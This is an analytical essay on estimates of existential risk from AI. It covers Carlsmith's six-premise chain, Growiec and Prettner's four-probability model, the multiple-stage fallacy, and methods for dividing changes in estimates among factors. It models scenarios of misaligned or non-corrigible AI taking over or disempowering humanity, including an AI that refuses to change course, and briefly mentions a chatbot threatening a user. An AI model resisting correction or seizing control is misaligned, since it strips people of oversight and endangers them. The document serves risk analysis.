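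Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of doom is significant, say at least 5%. They argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, an optimist who wants to stay below 5% must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance, which they call quite a strong attitude. It seems less strong given that a person reaches 75% by giving alignment a 50% chance, and oversight 50% if alignment fails. If she gave the plateaus only a 20% chance, she would need about 94% for alignment and oversight together.

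Survival routes and premise chains also differ in how an unlisted possibility affects the estimate. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) describes the survival approach as reversing the usual reasoning, because it assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. Overlooking a way out therefore makes the estimate of doom too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested one in which aligned superhuman AI systems restrain the others. If this had a 20% chance of working after everything else failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 5%.

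Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted in their reply that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons he might not. If he stays away, it will probably be because he is ill, has a better party to go to or lacks a babysitter, though the reason could be something bizarre. The comparison is less reassuring than it could be, because people don't have as much experience of surviving superintelligence as they have of parties.

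In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. A blogger who reviewed the book gives his own breakdown. He lists five things that could prevent doom, which he defines as misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and puts the probability of doom at 2.6%.

| What prevents doom | Chance it works, if the others don't | Chance it fails | Running product | Closest factor |
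|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% | Timelines, partly response |
| Roughly current training methods produce aligned AI | 70% | 30% | 27% | Alignment difficulty |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 8.1% | Alignment difficulty |
| People shut AI down after a near-miss | 60% | 40% | 3.2% | Response |
| AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% | None of the three |

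The two alignment steps account for most of the reduction, together dividing the risk by about eleven. For the first, he argues that developers reward AI systems for behaving well and that the resulting systems have been friendly so far. For the second, he expects researchers to read the systems' reasoning, build lie detectors and get help from AI itself. For the shutdown step, he points out that countries gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl. For the last step, he notes that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, couldn't have taken over the world from a computer terminal.

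He says that each probability assumes the others haven't worked out, but he may not have fully allowed for this. The second alignment step matters only if ordinary training has failed, in which case alignment is presumably harder than he expected. Yet he is optimistic about that step partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, the same kind of training that would already have failed. If he lowered his 70% for that step to 30%, his total would be 6%.

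His total doesn't depend on dates either, because he sets no deadline and expects superintelligent agents eventually, even if progress slows a lot. But his list did make one revision unusually easy to follow. He originally gave AI a 70% chance of being able to kill everyone, and raised it to 80% after learning that a powerful AI could probably run on a personal computer. With his other numbers unchanged, the total rises from 2.3% to 2.6%. The whole increase comes from his estimate of whether AI could kill everyone, which doesn't fall under timelines, alignment difficulty or society's response.

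### Two routes to doom in an economic model

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities. They define transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, and p1 is the chance that it arrives within some chosen period. If it arrives, p2 is the chance that it takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. If it takes over, p3 is the chance that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start. If its goals are aligned at first, p4 is the chance that it is non-corrigible, meaning that it can't or won't correct them when circumstances change.

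A takeover isn't necessarily bad in this model, whereas Christiano's definition covers only AI systems that people have failed to align. Growiec and Prettner expect a well-aligned, corrigible AI to bring enormous wealth if it takes over, because slow human decisions would no longer hold up the economy. They count doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment and allow two ways to get there:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

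The first term covers an AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers one that goes wrong later. For example, an AI might pursue economic growth on behalf of humans, cause pollution whose dangers nobody foresaw, and refuse to change course once the dangers were obvious.

One of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, "Aligned ASI (artificial superintelligence) Possible", sets p1 at 0.7, p2 at 0.9, p3 at 0.4 and p4 at 0.6. The chance that transformative AI arrives and takes over is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. The first route to doom then has a probability of 63% × 0.4 = 25.2%, and the second 63% × (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 22.7%. The total is 47.9%, which Growiec and Prettner match with the 50% attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The cultural plateau fan also has a p(doom) of 47.9%, but for quite different reasons.

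The same thing happens within their own table. Three scenarios with fairly similar totals are:

| Scenario | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Misaligned at the start | Goes wrong later | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9% | 10.5% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8% | 7.2% | 15% |

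Unlike Christiano's tree, this model can directly reflect a change in timelines. If the agnostic raises p1 from 0.5 to 0.9, the total rises from 19% to 34%. But people who accept either of the other two scenarios are already certain that transformative AI will arrive within the period, so news that it is coming sooner can't raise their p1.

Alignment difficulty appears as p3 and p4. Society's response has no probability of its own, because Growiec and Prettner treat a takeover as irreversible and include no later stage in which people might fight back. Better laws could still lower p2 by keeping humans in charge of important decisions, and more spending on safety research could lower p3. Growiec and Prettner also say that short timelines and competition between companies leave less time for alignment research. To include that effect, anyone who raised p1 would also have to raise p3.

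Growiec and Prettner chose the values of p1 to p4 to reproduce totals that people had already stated, so the match with Hinton's 50% is by design. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody has elicited expert estimates of these four probabilities, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to the people whose totals they reproduce. With 0.2 for p1 and 0.1 for each of the others, for instance, they get the superforecasters' 0.38%. The table therefore doesn't show why Hinton is more worried than the superforecasters. Experts have given separate probabilities for other breakdowns, as Carlsmith's reviewers did, and there are many forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

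Totals also need careful reading because they can cover different outcomes. Growiec and Prettner say that p(doom) usually means the probability of human extinction this century, and then put Christiano's at about 50%. Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans will die within ten years of powerful AI. His 46% figure includes futures in which nearly everybody lives.

Different versions of their paper also record a large drop in a public forecast. In February 2025, the mean forecast on Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 9%, with about eight percentage points due to AI. By March 2026 it was 5%, with about three points due to AI. In the four-probability model, cutting p1 or p2 by five-eighths would reduce the eight points to three, and so would the right combination of smaller cuts to all four. The two totals don't show which of these happened, or whether different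 people were forecasting.

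## Does breaking an estimate into steps bias the result?

Several of Carlsmith's reviewers suspected that his 5% estimate was low because of his method. They were thinking of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a misleadingly small number. Yudkowsky's *the multiple stage fallacy* takes its example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him a 2% chance of winning it. That is close to the 1.6% that six stages at 50% each would give. Trump won the nomination the following year, though that doesn't prove the 2% was wrong.

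### How a longer chain can lower the total

One cause of bias is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks that each of the three steps to doom (powerful AI arrives, it is misaligned, and society's response fails) is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. Her p(doom) is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%. If she splits each step into two, she has to give each of the six new steps about 89% to keep the same p(doom). If that feels overconfident and she says 80% again, her p(doom) falls by about half, to 26%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

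Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to the fallacy. In late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Someone who had learned to distrust 90% forecasts might have lowered the second number, even though the market price implied it was about that high.

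People also fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate later ones. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that Silver was probably imagining the later primaries with Trump as he was in August 2015. If Trump had already won the early stages, he would have been a stronger candidate than Silver assumed.

For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careless world, each of three failures has a 90% chance, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. If we don't know which world we are in, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the first failure is a strong sign that the world is careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%, and after two failures the chance of the third is 89%. The correct total is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36%, almost three times as high.

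The last cause of bias is that a chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith, for example, would have added a percentage point or two to his 5% for such routes.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities is sound if they are right, however many steps there are. A critic of a particular estimate therefore has to show which step's probability is too low or which route is missing, not just that the estimate has many steps.

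### Soares and Lifland turn the question round

Soares calculated how low a multi-step estimate would be if its author were only trying to look reasonably uncertain. Three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, and six give about 1.6%. He noticed that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and worried that the number of steps had largely determined it.

He also quickly assigned the six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. These multiply to 69%, eight points lower than the 77% from his three-step version. He thought his real probability was higher than both figures. His six-step figure is still 64 points above Carlsmith's on the same premises, so the number of steps can explain only a small part of their disagreement.

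Soares thought a fairer test would be to build a chain for survival as well. Cappelen and colleagues treat survival as getting at least one head from several coins, but Soares suggested that humanity might need every coin to come up heads. As an illustration, he imagined three things humanity must have to survive until 2070, and gave them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Those sound like cautious answers, but together they leave only a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that they weren't his own numbers. Someone who accepts both this chain and one that gives a 5% chance of doom has to work out which of her numbers are wrong.

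Carlsmith answered that this argument depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three things to survive. If alignment turned out to be easy, for example, humanity might survive with little time to prepare. The 22.5% is the chance of getting all three, so any chance of surviving without one of them has to be added to it. The survival chain, like Cappelen and colleagues' list, can therefore leave out ways to survive and make doom look too likely.

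Lifland made a related complaint by comparing the problem to a board game, in which a good player looks for a position from which she can expect to win, rather than just avoiding a loss on the next turn. For AI, he thought such a position would be one in which hardly anyone could still cause a catastrophe by releasing a misaligned system, perhaps because the main developers had agreed to slow down and safe AI systems were policing the rest. Carlsmith's chain describes how a catastrophe would happen, and Lifland thought this led readers to picture one dangerous system and forget how many developers there might be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that nobody could stop, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

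Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody releases such systems, and that he could have said so more prominently. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing well-aligned AI. Lifland replied that even someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent one.

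### What Carlsmith said in defence of the chain

Carlsmith accepted that splitting a claim into steps can mislead, but pointed out that not splitting it can hide how many things have to go wrong. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone judging this should consider the parts separately. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe had at least two such parts, since somebody has to build the AI and then it has to defeat us, and he regarded three as close to the minimum.

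His three-premise version came to 4.6%, which is some evidence that he wasn't just giving every step a comfortable number. His six answers multiply to the same result as six steps at about 61% each, and three steps at 61% would have given 23%. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so giving them to different people would be a better test.

He also rewrote the argument in positive terms, so that readers would estimate the chance of things going well at each point. This helps with people who think it is more respectable to give low probabilities to alarming claims. It doesn't answer Soares's objection, because any one success is enough to prevent the catastrophe. A person who gives 50% to each of six such successes gets a 98% chance of survival, by the same calculation as before.

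Carlsmith conceded more about conditioning. He said he was considering a change to his disempowerment premise, because AI might be especially likely to take over completely in worlds where it does a trillion dollars of damage. He doubted that all the steps were linked this way. For instance, whether alignment is technically easy has no obvious connection with whether governments are competent. But he allowed that our beliefs about the two could be connected, because someone who discovers that Yudkowsky was right about alignment has a reason to trust him more about governments.

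He was less worried about missing routes. Almost any story in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe includes the last three premises, so a missing route would mostly have to involve weak incentives or easy alignment. He didn't think such cases made up more than half the risk, but if they made up half, the full risk would be twice what the chain gives.

### People who gave both numbers

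The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters for the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises, and they also gave an overall probability. We can multiply each forecaster's answers for the premises and compare the product with the overall probability that person gave. We can do the same for the original reviewers.

This works for 27 people. It includes Soares's quick six-step numbers and leaves out those who skipped a premise or gave an unclear total. (It also leaves out the superforecaster listed as AI Expert 10, whose published answers are averages of two sets of forecasts.) For 21 of the 27, the two figures agree after rounding or to within about a tenth. The other six are:

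| Person | Premises multiply to | Stated total | Stated total divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Soares | 69% | above 77% | above 1.1 |
| Superforecaster, AI Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| Superforecaster, AI Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| Superforecaster, Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Superforecaster, Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

Five of the six gaps are in the direction the objection predicts. This is only weak evidence for the objection, because six tosses of a fair coin would give at least five heads about 11% of the time.

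The 21 agreements are even weaker evidence that the chain is unbiased. Many of these people probably got their totals by multiplying, as Lifland did when he wrote out the calculation that gave him 30%. The framing effect he worries about also wouldn't produce a gap, because a chain that leads someone to think about the wrong question can lower their probabilities for the premises and the total together.

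The two largest gaps may come from a misunderstanding of the survey. AI Expert 4 gave 7% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment, 6% for catastrophe and 5% for the total. These look like overall probabilities for each event, though the survey asked for the probability of each one given those before it. If so, this forecaster thought disempowerment had about a 71% chance (5 out of 7) once failures had caused a trillion dollars of damage, not the 5% shown in the table. AI Expert 9 may have made the same mistake with 40%, 15% and 10%. AI Expert 9's stated total of 15% also contradicts that forecaster's other answers, since the first five premises already multiply to 4%.

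Mistakes of this kind partly support the objection, because they are failures to condition on earlier steps. But they come from misunderstanding the question, and an interviewer could have caught them by reading the answers back. Kokotajlo's gap is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because he knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave four of the six premises at least 90%, and still believed that the product was too low.

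In an extra question, Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy to the superforecasters and asked whether their multiplied estimate differed significantly from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). Judging by the totals they reported, the two usually didn't differ significantly. Of the 17 superforecasters in the count above, 13 stated a total that matched their product, three a higher one and one a lower one.

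The group's medians can't settle the question either. Carlsmith notes that the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023 multiply to about 0.2%, whereas their median total was 1%. The medians of their earlier, individual forecasts multiply to 0.9%, which is higher than the median total of 0.3%. Such gaps can appear even when everyone multiplies correctly. For example, if three people judge two premises, one might give 20% to both, another 20% and 90%, and the third 90% and 20%. Their totals are 4%, 18% and 18%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and those medians multiply to 4%.

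### What experiments say about splitting a judgement

When a person's direct estimate differs from the one they get by multiplying the steps, the direct estimate may be wrong. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags. People preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on a single red from a bag that was half red. They also preferred this 50% bet to betting on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. People seem to stay too close to the probability of a single step, so they overestimate the chance that every step in a long chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will happen.

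Both mistakes could affect a direct estimate of p(doom). The estimate may be too high if the forecaster sees catastrophe as a long chain of events, as Carlsmith presents it, and too low if they agree with Lifland that any one of many developers could cause it. One experienced forecaster defended Carlsmith's method on the grounds that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war following a border clash, and that going through the steps corrects this. That advice is reasonable for border clashes, where forecasters can check how often the correction helps, but it is harder to know whether it applies to AI.

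Splitting an event into alternatives tends to raise the total estimate. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event brings more possibilities to mind. They asked students to estimate the percentage of US deaths due to different causes. Students who considered "natural causes" as a single category gave an average of 58%. Others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and those averages added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%.

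*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that someone who lists enough alternatives and slightly overestimates each can make almost anything look likely. This applies more to Christiano's outcome tree than to Carlsmith's chain, because Christiano adds up several kinds of bad outcome. If his figures for the four outcomes were each three percentage points too high, his total would be 12 points too high. A list also makes people overlook what it omits. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) removed several causes from a diagram of why a car might not start, people gave "all other problems" much less extra probability than the missing causes deserved.

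Splitting can still improve accuracy when people know more about the parts than about the whole. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying simpler ones. Multiplying helped when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of its size, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. P(doom) is also unfamiliar, but the comparison is limited. Someone estimating how much of a product a country buys can start from its population, which she may know quite well, but nobody knows as much about how often trillion-dollar AI disasters lead to the end of human control.

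### What a biased chain can still show

Suppose a person understates the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises by a tenth of its value. Her total will be only about half what it should be, since 0.9 multiplied by itself six times is 0.53. But if she makes the same error a year later, the ratio between her two totals will still be correct, and she can still see which premise changed and made her more worried, even though both totals are too low.

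The error won't always be so regular. A person who avoids extreme answers might say 5% when she means 1%. If she later comes to believe 10% and says so, her answer doubles although her belief has risen tenfold. Changes at the extremes will then look too small, and the chain will attribute too much of the overall change to premises with probabilities nearer 50%. Asking for odds might help, because 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 look more different than 1% and 10%.

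The same reasoning applies to comparisons between people. Kokotajlo's answer for disempowerment was almost five times Aschenbrenner's, and that remains their largest disagreement even if both answers are somewhat off. But comparing one person's direct estimate with another's product would be a mistake, as would comparing one person's direct estimate with their own product from a different time. Anyone who took Kokotajlo's 65% as his old view and multiplied the same premises again would conclude that he had become a third less worried, even though his views hadn't changed.

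## How can a change in the total be divided among the factors?

When the woman in the three-factor example heard that powerful AI was closer, she raised her estimates for timelines from 50% to 70%, misalignment from 40% to 50% and failure of the response from 50% to 60%. This raised her p(doom) from 10% to 21%. She can divide the increase among the factors by comparing ratios or counting percentage points.

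### Dividing a ratio

Her new probability is 1.4 times the old one for timelines, 1.25 times for misalignment and 1.2 times for response. Together these increases account for the whole rise in her total from 10% to 21%, because 1.4 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 2.1.

Ratios multiply, though, and shares of a change have to add up. Logarithms solve this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

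ln(2.1) = ln(1.4) + ln(1.25) + ln(1.2)

0.74 = 0.34 + 0.22 + 0.18

On this measure, timelines account for 45% of the change, alignment difficulty for 30% and response for 25%. Environmental researchers use the same identity. For example, *LMDI Decomposition Analysis of E-Waste Generation in the ASEAN* splits the growth of electronic waste in Southeast Asia into three effects whose ratios multiply to the total change.

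The method also works for differences between people. The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises is about 84 times Aschenbrenner's. On a log scale, disempowerment accounts for 35% of that gap, timelines for 25%, catastrophe for 15%, alignment difficulty for 14%, high-impact failures for 7% and incentives for 3%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* gave one reason to prefer ratios for such comparisons, which is that general differences in optimism distort estimates of absolute risk more than estimates of relative risk.

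When the factors' changes cancel, they can't be expressed as shares of the total change, because that change is zero. In the earlier case where the woman's shorter timelines and lower estimate of misalignment left her total at 10%, the logarithms are +0.47 and −0.47, which correctly show two large changes in opposite directions.

Using logarithms also requires the total to be a product of the factors. Christiano's total is a sum of separate outcomes, so he could explain a change in it by subtracting the old probability of each outcome from the new one. Growiec and Prettner's model combines products and sums. The chance that transformative AI arrives and the chance that it takes over both multiply the rest of the model, so logarithms work for them. Logarithms don't work for the chance that the AI is misaligned from the start, because it appears as p3 in one route to doom and as 1 − p3 in the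 other, so no single ratio multiplies the total when it changes.

### Dividing percentage points

Most people would describe the woman's change as 11 percentage points. An obvious way to divide those points among the factors is to update one factor at a time and record how much the total moves at each step. Banks do this to find out why a forecast of loan losses has changed since the last one, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) calls it walk analysis. The steps always add up to the whole change, but the amount for each factor can depend on the order in which the factors are updated.

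If the woman updates timelines first, her total goes from 10% to 14%, a rise of four points. If she updates timelines last, it goes from 15% to 21%, a rise of six. The increase in timelines is the same in both cases, but it adds more to the total once she thinks that AI is more dangerous. The full set of orders is:

| Order in which she updates | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
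| Timelines, alignment, response | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Timelines, response, alignment | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Alignment, timelines, response | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Alignment, response, timelines | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Response, timelines, alignment | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Response, alignment, timelines | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **3.3** | **2.7** |

The average over all the orders is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) lists the conditions that characterize it. The shares add up to the whole, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor who makes no difference gets nothing. Linearity, the last condition, lets us divide each part of a sum separately and add the results. This suits Growiec and Prettner's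 model because we can treat its two routes to doom one at a time.

Applying the logarithmic shares to the woman's 11 points also gives 5.0, 3.3 and 2.7. The two methods agree this closely only because her changes were moderate. The order matters a lot for the 43-point gap between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo. Replacing Aschenbrenner's 20% for disempowerment with Kokotajlo's 95% adds two points if we do it first and 34 if we do it last. The average over all 720 orders is 13 points, or 31% of the gap, compared with 35% using logarithms. Both methods still give disempowerment the largest share and timelines the second largest.

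Mei and Lin note that an exact Shapley calculation with k inputs requires a forecast for every combination of old and new values, or 2^k forecasts. This can be impractical for a bank with many inputs and a slow forecasting system. Carlsmith's six premises have only 64 combinations, which a spreadsheet can calculate immediately. For p(doom), it is harder to find people who have published estimates of each factor both before and after a change.

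### When the risk depends on the arrival date

A person's p(doom) may also be an average of the risks at different arrival dates. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for estimates of this kind. He posted his own on 15 September, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT's release.

He began with about a 50% overall chance of existential catastrophe and divided the other 50% among three ways of avoiding it. He gave 10% to alignment being fairly easy, 20% to researchers solving it mostly through hard technical work, and 20% to technical work with a lot of help from governance and coordination. He thought extra time would probably matter most for the technical work. He was less sure that it would help with coordination, because the leaders of a later race might not care about alignment. He then used these intuitions to estimate the risk for each period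 in which AGI might arrive.

The right half of the table shows what would happen if he halved his probability for every period and then added the remaining 50% to 2025–2030.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Lifland's probability | Contribution to total | Probability after the shift | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0.5% | 0.33% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% | 54% | 32.40% |
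| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% | 14% | 7.70% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10% | 19% | 8.55% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **50.45%** | **100%** | **55.23%** |

This large change in his timelines raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from 9% to more than 54%, but it raises the total by less than five points. Even if he became certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, his total would be only 60%. The total is a weighted average of the risks for each arrival period, which range from 45% to 65%, so if those risks stay the same, no change in dates can move it outside that range.

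The same shift would change the total much more if the total counted only AGI that arrives before a deadline. The chance of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2040 is the sum of the first three rows, and the shift raises it from 21% to 40%.

Lifland called his answer exploratory and its translation into numbers very rough, so the drop from 65% to 45% is weak evidence about how much time helps. Someone who thought an early arrival was several times as dangerous as a late one would change their total estimate more in response to the same news.

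When a person revises both the dates and the risks, we can separate the two with a method from demography. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their different age distributions, and how much from different death rates at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give her formulas. If we replace age groups with arrival periods and death rates with the risk of catastrophe, they become:

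part due to dates = sum over periods of (change in probability × average of old and new risk)

part due to risk = sum over periods of (change in risk × average of old and new probability)

Suppose Lifland had made the shift in the table and had also raised his risk for 2025–2030 from 60% to 75%. His total would have gone from 50.5% to 63.3%, a rise of 12.9 percentage points before rounding. Kitagawa's formulas attribute 8.2 points to the change in dates and 4.7 to the change in risk.

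She also had a three-part version, which keeps the interaction separate. With the old risks, the new dates add 4.8 points. With the old dates, the new risk adds only 1.2, because he had thought AGI was unlikely to arrive in the period he now sees as more dangerous. The other 6.9 points, over half of the change, are the interaction. They come from the two revisions together, because he now expects AGI in that period. The two-part version gives half of the interaction to each revision. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) describes the general rule that dividing every interaction equally among the factors involved gives the Shapley values.

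This method separates timelines from everything else, but it doesn't separate alignment difficulty from society's response, because Lifland's risk for each period includes both. When a reader asked whether his numbers implied that misaligned AGI would always cause a catastrophe, he said they didn't, and that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause one.

### What a new total can rule out

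People often publish a new total without new probabilities for the factors. We then can't divide the change among the factors, but we may be able to rule out some explanations. No probability can exceed 100%, so raising a factor that starts at 65% can multiply the total by at most 100/65, or about 1.5.

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, Carlsmith added a note to his report to say that his total had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. He gave no new values for the premises. The table shows how high his total could have gone if only one premise had changed.

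| Premise | Value in 2021 | Total if this premise alone rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Shorter timelines can't explain the increase by themselves. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and that people would have strong incentives to build them, his total would have been only 9.9%. So if his 2021 values were exact and his new total came from the same chain, his probability for at least one of the later premises must also have risen.

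A change in alignment difficulty or disempowerment alone could have raised his total that much, but either would have had to go from 40% to at least 78%. Smaller changes to several premises could also have done so. For example, his total would have reached about 10% if he had raised incentives from 80% to 95%, alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 47% each, and high-impact failures from 65% to 77%.

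Carlsmith's own explanation is closer to this last possibility. He had already raised his total by March 2022, when he gave a talk at Harvard. In the transcript, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he says he had become more worried "especially for premises two through five", which run from incentives to disempowerment, but hadn't pinned down his current estimates. His remark fits the calculation and suggests that the date at which APS systems become feasible wasn't the main reason for the increase. We can't use it to divide the increase between alignment difficulty and response, since he named premises belonging to both.

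The calculation assumes that the total comes only from the chain of premises. If Carlsmith's new figure included even one percentage point for other routes to catastrophe, raising the timelines and incentives premises to 100% would have been enough to bring it to almost 11%. He also said in the talk that he worried that having so many premises pushed his answer down. Some of the increase could be a correction for that bias, though he didn't say so.

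His estimates also varied with his mood, and he told the Harvard audience that they could reach 40% or higher. The calculation shows which premises would have to change for the two totals to be consistent, but a change in mood could explain the difference without any new argument or evidence.

These limits are most informative about people whose factors were already high. Aschenbrenner gave the timelines premise a probability of only 25%, so becoming certain of it would have quadrupled his total. Kokotajlo gave it 77%, so the same change would have raised his total by less than a third. The method doesn't help with decreases, because a low enough value for any one premise could explain any fall in the total.

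### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Mei and Lin warn that a Shapley calculation makes sense only if every combination of old and new inputs makes sense. For example, a bank's new model may not run on the bank's old data. They recommend treating inputs that depend on each other as a single block, or using a justifiable hierarchy.

The woman's factors depend on each other in this way, since she raised her estimates for misalignment and a failed response only because an earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare. Yet the calculation includes a mixture she would never believe, in which she keeps her old timelines but still allows for the lost time. It assigns five of the 11 points to the timelines factor, although the news about dates caused the whole rise and her total wouldn't have risen at all without it. Treating the three factors as one block would avoid the impossible mixture, but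 she could then no longer divide the change among them.

The result also depends on how the premises are grouped. Alignment difficulty accounts for 22% of the logarithmic gap between Aschenbrenner's and Kokotajlo's estimates if it includes Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures, but 14% if that premise is counted under society's response. Mei and Lin advise choosing the groups before looking at the results, which makes it harder to pick the grouping that suits one's theory.

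Rounding can affect these conclusions. Carlsmith's 2021 values are all multiples of five. If he rounded each to the nearest five, the unrounded values could multiply to anything from 3.9% to 6.6%. With the highest of those values for the later premises, setting both timelines and incentives to 100% would give 11.9%, so we could no longer conclude that a later premise had risen. The conclusion about timelines would still hold, because setting timelines alone to 100% would give at most 9.8%. Low totals are particularly sensitive to rounding. Someone who goes from 1.4% to 1.6% and reports whole numbers will appear to have doubled her estimate from 1% to 2%.

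A total can also change because its definition changes. The commenter who recommended relative comparisons pointed out that a narrow definition of "existential risk from misaligned AI" moves some dangers into other categories and so lowers the estimate. Changing the condition on which an estimate is based can mislead in the same way. Carlsmith's estimate is 5.1%, but the same values give 7.9% if APS systems are assumed to be feasible by 2070. A reader who compared the two figures could mistake this increase of more than half for a change in Carlsmith's views.

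Dividing a change among the factors doesn't show whether a single event, such as the release of ChatGPT, changed them all. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, and cautions that the result is arithmetic and doesn't identify a mechanism. Women might have a higher death rate at a given age because of an illness itself, differences in catheter use, or how doctors fill in death certificates. Similarly, someone could raise their probability of misalignment after watching a chatbot threaten a user or after reading a ten-year-old argument, and the division would be the same in either case.

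## Which premises did superforecasters revise between September 2022 and May 2023?

Good Judgment's superforecasters assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises in September 2022, two to three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again in May 2023, about two months after GPT-4 came out. Their median estimates rose for the first three premises and fell for the last three. The median of the overall probabilities they stated rose from 0.3% to 1%.

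### How the medians moved

The Future Fund started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract. At first, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and change their answers, and 12 more superforecasters joined. A final round of updates followed in May 2023. The May figures are medians of everyone's latest forecasts, so they may include some answers last changed before ChatGPT's release.

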